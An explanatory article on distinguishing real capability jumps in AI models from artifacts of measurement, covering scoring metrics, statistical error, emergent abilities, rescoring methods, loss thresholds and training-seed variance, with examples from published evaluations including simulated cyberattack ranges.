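# Telling real AI capability jumps from measurement artifacts

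## What a capability jump is and how measurement can create one

A capability jump is a rise in what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that is larger than expected at that step, usually the step from one model to its successor. Developers and outside evaluators look for such jumps mainly in test scores. A rise in a score without a matching rise in ability is a spurious jump. The difference matters most when a score has consequences. For example, a trigger is a rule that requires an action, such as notifying a regulator, when a measurement meets a stated condition. Because a trigger depends on the score, a spurious jump can set it off.

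### Benchmarks and pass rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and gives ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, as an example of their influence. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the result helped start the current era of AI. Most benchmarks now test large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and respond with text or computer code.

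In the simplest case, the model answers each question once, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the pass rate is the share of answers marked right. The grader may be a short program, another AI model or a person. Many newer tests examine agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to finish a task such as repairing software. An agent is tested inside a harness, which consists of the software, tools, computing resources and limits that surround the model.

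A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, and there is more than one even when each output is simply marked right or wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of its attempts. The same agent's expected score on that task is 75% if the metric counts only the first attempt, 42% if all three of three attempts must succeed, and about 98% if one success in three is enough.

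### Why a score is an inference

Evaluators can't observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, so they choose tasks that seem to require it, choose a metric, and infer the ability from the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the benchmark GSM8K, where the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The inference can fail at any of these steps. For example, the same review points out that a competition that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on its problems is poor evidence of ability on problems with larger numbers.

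The questions are also only a sample. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who want to know what a model can do are nearly always interested in generalized accuracy.

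The circumstances of a test also affect the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, treat a model's result on a question as the sum of its true performance on that question, the effects of phrasing, model settings and surrounding context, and random error. To measure the effect of phrasing, they gave seven openly available models eight tasks in many different wordings. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the score on the benchmark's original wording differed systematically from the average over the variants, by up to 15 percentage points. These models were small by current standards, so the 15-point figure may not apply to newer ones, although Jo and Wilson also found some bias in the larger GPT-4.1.

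Published results often leave this uncertainty out. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Emergent abilities

Language models generally improve as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and training computation. Much of that improvement follows smooth curves that researchers can extend to predict how the next model will perform. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of sudden improvement that did not fit such curves. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

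One of their examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. Performance then rose sharply at about 2·10²² arithmetic operations of training and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but only at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The definition is still in use, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts other researchers' argument that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric.

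The 2022 definition compares small models with large ones, but a developer's next model seldom differs from the last in size alone. Wei and colleagues already had evidence that size was not the only factor. On 14 tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while a LaMDA model and a GPT-3 model, each more than twice as large, did little better than guessing. Possible reasons included better training data and a different design. The notion of a capability jump therefore compares the rise with the expected gain, regardless of whether size or something else caused it.

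### What an observed rise consists of

When a new model scores higher than its predecessor, the rise can be broken down as follows:

**observed rise = real change in ability + effect of the scoring rule + chance + changed test conditions + leaked answers or faulty tasks + distortion near the test's limits**

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results by computer, rose from 42% to 95% with no change to the model. A researcher looked into the initial failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key read "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact reproduction impossible. The higher score came after the team fixed these faults and put the model in a less restrictive harness.

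Each of the five measurement terms can hide a real jump as well as create an apparent one. In this case, anyone who had relied on the first result would have badly underrated the model, and a trigger set at, say, 60% would not have gone off.

| Term | How it can create a rise | How it can hide a real jump |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | All-or-nothing marking turns steady improvement into a sudden step | A rigid grader rejects right answers, or an average over many skills buries a leap in one of them |
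| Chance | The new model has a lucky run, or the questions happen to suit it | The new model has an unlucky run |
| Changed test conditions | The new model gets more computing time, better tools or a better prompt than the old one had | The new model gets a worse prompt or harness, or a faulty installation |
| Leaked answers or faulty tasks | The new model met the answers in training, or exploits a loophole in the tasks | The old model met the answers, so its score was already too high, or broken tasks cap what any model can score |
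| The test's limits | Earlier progress took place below the level the test can register, so the first visible gain looks sudden | Little room remains at the top, so a large improvement adds only a point or two |

Test conditions can change a score considerably even without an outright mistake. In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Conditions can also lower a score without anyone noticing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), warns that a provider may run a model in a degraded state, for example by storing its parameters with less precision, and that this is hard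 to detect from overall scores.

The sum resembles Jo and Wilson's, but theirs describes a single result, whereas a rise is the difference between two. An error that affects both models equally cancels out, so if an awkward phrasing lowers both the old and the new model's scores by 5 points, the rise is unaffected. But Jo and Wilson found that the effect of phrasing had no consistent direction. On one task about rhyming words, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised the scores of two others. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that using the same test for both models removes the problem.

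The terms are also unlikely to add up neatly in practice, because they interact. For instance, leaked answers can add very little to a score that is already near the top. The sum is most useful as a list of explanations to rule out, ordered roughly from least to most effort. Evaluators who have kept the model's answers can rescore them under a different rule without rerunning the model. Estimating the effect of chance takes question-by-question results and sometimes repeated runs. Evaluators may need to rerun the old model in the new harness to isolate the effect of test conditions, and they may need new questions to rule out leaked answers.

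### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail by firing when there was no real jump (a false alarm) or by not firing when there was one (a miss).

Suppose a company must notify a regulator, or one state must notify others, when a model's score on a test of hacking skills rises by more than a set amount. After a false alarm, the company has to disclose information it would rather keep confidential, and perhaps delay a release while officials investigate. A false alarm between states could do more harm, because a government that hears of a rival's sudden advance may speed up its own programme before anyone has found the grading error. If false alarms are frequent, recipients also learn to treat each notice as routine, and they take even a correct one less seriously.

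A miss mainly harms those who would have used the warning. Without it, operators of hospitals or power grids do not hurry to patch their systems, and the regulator does not ask about safeguards. A duty to notify can even leave them worse off than no rule would, because they may take the absence of a notice as a sign that nothing has happened. Misses are also harder to discover than false alarms, because they produce no notice to investigate and may leave no trace until somebody uses the ability. The company that has to notify usually holds the test data, and it has a reason to attribute an inconvenient rise in scores to a measurement artifact.

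For a given test, raising the threshold for declaring a capability jump reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Better measurement can reduce both kinds of error.

### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Chance is the one term in the sum for which there is a ready formula. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different result, and the standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For right-or-wrong questions that are independent of one another, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

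standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, in this case from about 40% to about 60%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated in this way would contain the model's true pass rate.

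Suppose a successor answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a gain of 10 points. The difference between the two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, because both contain chance error. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 7 points. The confidence interval for the gain then runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the result is compatible with no improvement. Larger tests reduce the standard error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, notes that a gap of 2 points on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is still often within the noise.

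Power is the probability that a statistical test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose the successor's true pass rate is 10 points higher, 60% against 50%, and the evaluator reports an improvement only when the 95% interval is entirely above zero. With 100 questions, the evaluator would report the improvement about 30% of the time. With 400 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 3.5 points and power rises to about 80%. A result of "no significant change" on a small test is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

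These calculations cover only part of the uncertainty. When an AI model does the grading, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions add variation that the simple formula leaves out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in two applications. Even a carefully calculated standard error can't show whether a grader is rejecting right answers. The rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, for example, would pass a significance test with only a few dozen questions.

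### Comparing the rise with the expected gain

A capability jump should be measured against the expected improvement rather than against zero, the baseline used so far, because new models usually do better than old ones. Anthropic reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year. If that progress had come in four equal steps, each would have been about 10 points. With enough questions, a trigger that fired at every statistically significant rise would have fired at all four steps, even though each one matched the trend.

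The expected gain is the improvement that a chosen baseline, such as a past trend, predicts for the next model. An observed rise is evidence of a jump only if it exceeds the expected gain by more than the other terms can explain. In the 400-question example, with an old pass rate of 50% and an expected gain of 10 points, an observed rise of 10 points is clearly above zero but gives no sign of a jump. The observed rise has to reach about 17 points for its 95% interval to lie wholly above the expected gain. For the test to detect a jump four times out of five, the true rise has to be close to 20 points.

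## Checking whether the scoring rule created the jump

Evaluators should check the scoring rule first, since rescoring saved answers takes little effort. The main support for doing so is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), which argued that the emergent abilities reported up to then probably reflected the researchers' choice of metric rather than a sudden change in the models.

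### How steady improvement can look sudden

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

The average loss falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues write the decline as a power law:

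loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. They use this form for illustration, and any smooth decline would serve. By the definition of the loss, the probability that the model gets a single token right is

p = e^(−loss)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls. Now suppose the metric is exact match, so that an answer of L tokens earns a point only if every token is right. If errors at different positions are independent of one another, the model earns the point with probability

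p^L = e^(−L × loss)

Raising p to the power L keeps the score near zero until p is high, and then the score climbs quickly. For longer answers, the climb starts at a higher p and is steeper.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
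| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

On 20-token answers, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.70 to 0.71 adds about 0.03 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 adds more than 8 points. Both changes reduce the average number of wrong tokens by 0.2, so a metric that counts wrong tokens shows equal progress. One such metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one.

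Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even though the answer is a single letter. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between that probability and 1, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. If the probability passes 50% on many questions at about the same model size, the overall grade jumps.

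### Why a small test can show zero

Exact match also makes weak abilities hard to see. A test with n questions cannot register any score between 0 and 1/n, a limit Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. The model with p = 0.8 has a true exact-match rate of 1.15% on 20-token answers, so its probability of failing every question on a 100-question test is (1 − 0.0115)^100, or 31%. The model with p = 0.7 fails all 100 about 92% of the time. A chart of the models with p of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 could easily show 0%, 0% and 12%, and a reader would conclude that the largest model had gained an ability the others lacked.

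A score of zero on n questions rules out, at 95% confidence, only true success rates above roughly 3/n. A model that fails all 100 questions may still have a success rate of almost 3%. The evaluator needs about 260 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success from the model with p = 0.8.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic, where Wei and colleagues had reported emergence in GPT-3. They asked four models in the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, the same answers showed steady improvement. They then generated more questions to measure accuracy more finely,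 and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Scores also changed with answer length much as the formula predicts, falling roughly geometrically under exact match.

Their second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under most reasonable metrics, but it appeared under at most 5 of the 39 they examined. In another researcher's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share would also be high if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. The rescoring of Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, is stronger evidence. On tasks where LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

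For the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, but when they counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a series correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that one caused any particular jump in a language model.

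One weakness of this evidence is that it covers few model sizes. The arithmetic test used four GPT-3 models, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. A smooth line through four points could easily miss a sudden change between those two sizes.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on 20-token answers. If the errors are independent, about 12% of its answers are entirely right. If the errors all fall in the same tenth of the answers, 90% are entirely right. A model could in principle move from 12% to 90% with no change in per-token accuracy, for instance by learning a method that either works completely or fails completely. Counting wrong tokens would not reveal that change.

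Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They also warn that researchers can check so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some will show a jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of combinations.

### How to rescore a model's answers

The same method works for an evaluator who has a new model, its predecessors and a suspicious rise:

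1. Keep the outputs fixed. Save every answer from every model, along with the probabilities the model assigned if they are available. Running the models again at this stage would mix in chance and any change in test conditions.
2. Rescore the saved answers with a continuous metric for the same task. For short answers this can be token edit distance or the log-probability of the right answer. For multiple-choice questions it can be the Brier score, and for agents the number of steps completed.
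3. Add questions, or more attempts per question, wherever the older models score at or near zero.
4. Plot both metrics for all the models. Extend the continuous curve from the older models to the new one, convert the result back into the original metric, and compare it with the score the new model actually got.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes much the same comparison as a formal test. It predicts that an ability that appears suddenly under a thresholded metric will improve gradually under a continuous one. A break in the continuous metric would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

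Suppose three successive models score 1%, 12% and 36% by exact match on a test with 20-token answers. The second model gained 11 points, so an evaluator who expected the same gain again would mistake the third model's 24-point gain for a jump. Rescoring the saved answers by token gives error rates of 20%, 10% and 5%. The error rate halved from each model to the next, so the third model is on trend. If the trend continues, the fourth model will get 2.5% of tokens wrong and score about 60% by exact match. A score of 82% would imply an error rate of only 1%, a fivefold reduction instead of the expected twofold one, so the rise would stand out under either metric.

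The evaluator can get nearly the same answer without token-level data. Because −ln(p^L) = L × loss, the negative logarithm of an exact-match score should fall as smoothly as the loss does. For the three models it is 4.5, 2.1 and 1.0, so it again roughly halves each time. This shortcut only works if the test is large enough for the weaker models to score above zero.

If the converted forecast matches the new score, the rise looked sudden because of the exact-match metric. If the continuous metric also departs from its trend, the evaluator has to look for another explanation, such as changed test conditions, leaked answers or a real jump. If the continuous metric stays on trend but the exact-match score is far above the converted forecast, the errors have probably become more concentrated in certain answers, and the evaluator should read the answers to find out what the new model does differently.

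Evaluators should choose the continuous metric before they see the new model's results. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a researcher can make an emergent ability appear or disappear by changing the metric. A company that would rather not report a jump could try metrics until one gave a smooth curve.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends varying the prompts and removing the solved examples, both of which require new runs. It also recommends comparing questions of similar difficulty, which does not require new runs. This helps because an average over easy and hard questions can hide a change that affects only the hard ones.

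### Measuring very low success rates

Adding questions is expensive when experts have to write them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, added attempts instead. Their method, PassUntil, lets a model retry the same question until it has succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. The estimated pass rate, successes divided by attempts, can be as low as 1 in 100,000. Hu and colleagues preferred this to changing the metric because a smooth curve for another quantity does not explain why exact match, the result people care about, suddenly rises.

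They trained a series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's performance. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. Other predictions were less accurate. On a task of naming a film from a string of emoji, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the second largest.

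Hu and colleagues found that small models were improving steadily where ordinary evaluation had recorded zeros. Even with finer measurement, on five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns, improvement sped up with size in a way that the standard scaling formula could not fit.

PassUntil does not work on tests where guessing earns points. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing passes 25% of the time, which hides any small improvement. Lucky answers can also be a problem in open-ended tests. Hu and colleagues had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by accident.

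Making a hundred thousand attempts per question is impractical for most tests of agents, where one attempt can take hours. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) studied how to estimate rare successes from a limited number of attempts. They assume that success rates across questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the observed counts of successes and attempts. They also make more attempts on the questions that are hardest for the model, because these determine how performance grows with repeated attempts. In their comparisons, the fitted distribution predicted success over many attempts better than the usual method, which extends a straight line on logarithmic axes.

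Low success rates matter when someone can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1.15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 69%. But if this model had only one attempt at each of a few dozen questions, it would probably fail them all and appear unable to do the task. The calculation does not cover attempts that build on earlier ones, such as when an agent reads an error message and repairs its own code. Kazdan and colleagues also exclude such attempts from their analysis.

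### When every step has to succeed

For some dangerous tasks, exact match is the right metric. An attacker who wants to take over a company's network has to find a way in, obtain passwords, move between machines and gain control of the central server. If any of these steps fails for good, the takeover fails. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is roughly p^L, where p is now the chance of completing a step and L is the number of steps. A sharp rise in this probability is a real change in risk, even if p rose smoothly.

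Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that the model finishes with probability s has about

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, H is about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. Going from 99% to 99.9% per step looks like a negligible gain on a test of single steps, yet it multiplies the length of feasible tasks by ten.

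The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard and independent, and that no error can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate is constant by having models look up a number in a list each round and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first round, but within 15 rounds even the best of them had made an error in more than half of its runs. The error rate rose as the runs went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier rounds, the models made more new mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

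These departures from the formula can make its estimate too low or too high. An evaluator who averages step accuracy over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, will get too low a value for p and underestimate how often the model finishes. The formula also underestimates a model that notices and repairs its errors. It overestimates completion when some steps are harder than others. If 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 30% of the time, the average is 98% and the formula predicts that the model will finish about half of its attempts, but it will finish only 30%. Evaluators should therefore measure completion of the whole task directly where they can, and use p^L mainly to understand the result.

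The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports both kinds of score for The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10.

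A rough calculation relates the average number of steps completed to the rate of full takeovers. If every step had the same independent chance of success and each attempt ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would mean a success rate of about 95% per step, and an average of 22 would mean nearly 98%. The failure rate per step would have halved, and the predicted rate of full takeovers would have risen from about a fifth to just under a half. The actual rates were lower, at 0 and 3 out of 10, as they would be if some of the later steps were harder than the rest. Ten attempts per model is also a very small sample. Even if both models had the same true rate, three successes in 20 attempts would all come from the newer model about one time in ten.

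AISI's later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a much sharper change on a harder simulated network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with its safeguards against hacking disabled, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in the same way, solved it in every completed run. Step-by-step results might show that the later models had improved steadily, but the difference between an attack that always fails and one that always succeeds would matter just as much to someone defending a similar network.

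Rescoring is still useful in such cases because it helps establish whether the rise was expected. The evaluator can forecast p from earlier models and convert it into a forecast of whole-task completions. If the new model matches that forecast, its rise is not a capability jump, though the danger has still increased. The metric should also fit the harm. An attack that stops at step 20 may already have stolen customers' data, in which case partial credit describes the risk better than a count of full takeovers.

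### Smooth in hindsight but hard to predict

Fitting a smooth curve to existing results is easier than predicting the next result. An evaluator who wants to call a rise "expected" needs to be able to make that prediction, and later research suggests that a continuous metric is often not enough to do so.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) showed this for multiple-choice tests. The three researchers who made the 2023 argument also worked on this paper. The team followed individual questions through the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a grade, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40%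 when the team rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to 1. Converting the result into right-or-wrong grades weakened the relationship further.

This is because the grade also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a four-option question will answer correctly if it splits the other 60% equally among the wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them. To predict the grade, a forecaster must know how the probability of each wrong option will change as models grow, and these probabilities fluctuate a lot. The Brier score depends on them too, and in this study it was hardly more predictable than the rescaled probabilities. So although the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, it is a poor basis for forecasting the next model's score.

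Published results disagree about how often benchmark scores change predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to read or rose suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the experimental set-up. Scores on a test of common-sense questions went up and down in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's, although the two groups trained models on some of the same data.

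Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. In 130 training experiments at Apple, they found that the negative logarithm of accuracy, after a correction for guessing, falls as a power law in training computation, as the p^L derivation predicts. Using only the smaller training runs, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks. The error on GSM8K's word problems was 5.6 points.

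The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models the same way and tested them on popular benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues used a wider range of tasks and other people's models. Krajewski's team also fitted its curves only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. An evaluator can use this method to estimate how far an ability will probably rise once it scores clearly above chance. The method is much less useful for predicting when an ability that still scores near zero will appear, which is the case that worries people most.

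How far a forecast extrapolates also affects its reliability. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted pass rates on mathematics problems for the largest model in a family. Forecasts based on training computation became reliable only when they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. The researchers also tried forecasting from the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The formula linking this probability to the pass rate was stable even when they fitted it to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

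By October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues had concluded from the evidence in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it. They rely on other researchers' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities from the loss. This gives evaluators a useful check within a single series of models, but companies usually change the training data between releases, and then equal losses no longer imply equal abilities.

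*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence, because some sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics.

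## Finding real jumps that smooth curves hide

A continuous metric removes many apparent jumps, but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points to four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, on which Wei and colleagues found a sharp rise even with partial credit. An evaluator who expects every sudden rise to vanish under a better metric may dismiss a real one. Averaging makes this mistake more likely, because a smooth mean can hide a jump in one skill or one training run.

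Partial credit also has to fit the skill being tested. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is off by 7,000, but token edit distance counts only one wrong digit. A better score on that metric may mean the answers look more like correct ones while the arithmetic is still poor.

The survey also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. For each series of models, they divided the range of scores by the typical difference between neighbouring models' scores, and counted a jump only if the result was above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5. The finding that few metrics show emergence therefore depends partly on a very strict cut-off.

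### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of against model size. For each benchmark, the results of all three models fell on a single curve. The results of 28 smaller models, which the team trained on varying amounts of text, mostly fell on the same curves.

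On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four consisted of exam questions and math word problems in both languages. On these, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the trend in both of these continuous metrics changed at a loss threshold too. The Brier score was already falling before that point, but a model that is guessing can lower its Brier score just by becoming less confident. A model that always assigns 25% to each of four options gets a Brier score, summed over the options, of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models whose loss was above the threshold did no better than this. Evaluators who rescore answers should therefore mark the guessing level on the continuous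 metric too.

The threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a leap, since scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed it. Even so, it defeats forecasts. With a fixed amount of training text, the power law for the loss of a model with N parameters has a constant term:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are positive constants. A loss threshold η then corresponds to a model size of N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). A developer can calculate this size only after some model has crossed the threshold, because the flat part of the curve gives no clue to the value of η. Until then, the trend predicts no gain at all.

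The figure of 2.2 does not apply to other companies' models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. Loss values from different corpora are therefore not comparable. Today's leading models passed the level of these tests long ago, and Du and colleagues say larger models are not guaranteed to meet new thresholds.

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models matched in perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, but performed very differently on later tasks. They also describe work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues still found a sharp transition when they measured it by loss. This result may matter more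 for current models than the value of any one threshold, because a modest change in the data mixture could produce a large gain in one area of knowledge.

### The same training can succeed or fail

Du and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their results don't show how much depends on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training many times, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting values and the order of the data.

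In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, with some models solving most of the longer problems and others almost none. A chart with one model per size could show a steady climb or a sudden leap, depending on the seeds. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two and three layers.

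Exact match might have produced the two clusters by itself, but the clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous metric. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, and then averaged over all answers.

Hundreds of full training runs would be too expensive for a large language model. Zhao and colleagues therefore took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions in the style of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They did this with 80 different reinitialisations per setting. The results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters depended on the share of exam questions in the mixture:

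- With 5% exam questions, most runs scored close to zero.
- With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level of 25%.

The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached the guessing level with only 10% exam questions. At that setting, the smaller model's results also formed two clusters when measured by loss. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. Measuring loss also revealed some clusters among weak models that were not visible in accuracy. The general training loss of the 80 runs formed one smooth hump, so a developer watching only that number would have seen no sign of the split.

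This is good evidence that clusters can occur in a real language model, but the skill tested was modest. The models near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the better cluster's scores started at the level expected from guessing. The runs also shared most of their starting weights. These results are far from showing that luck decides whether a frontier model can, for example, discover software vulnerabilities.

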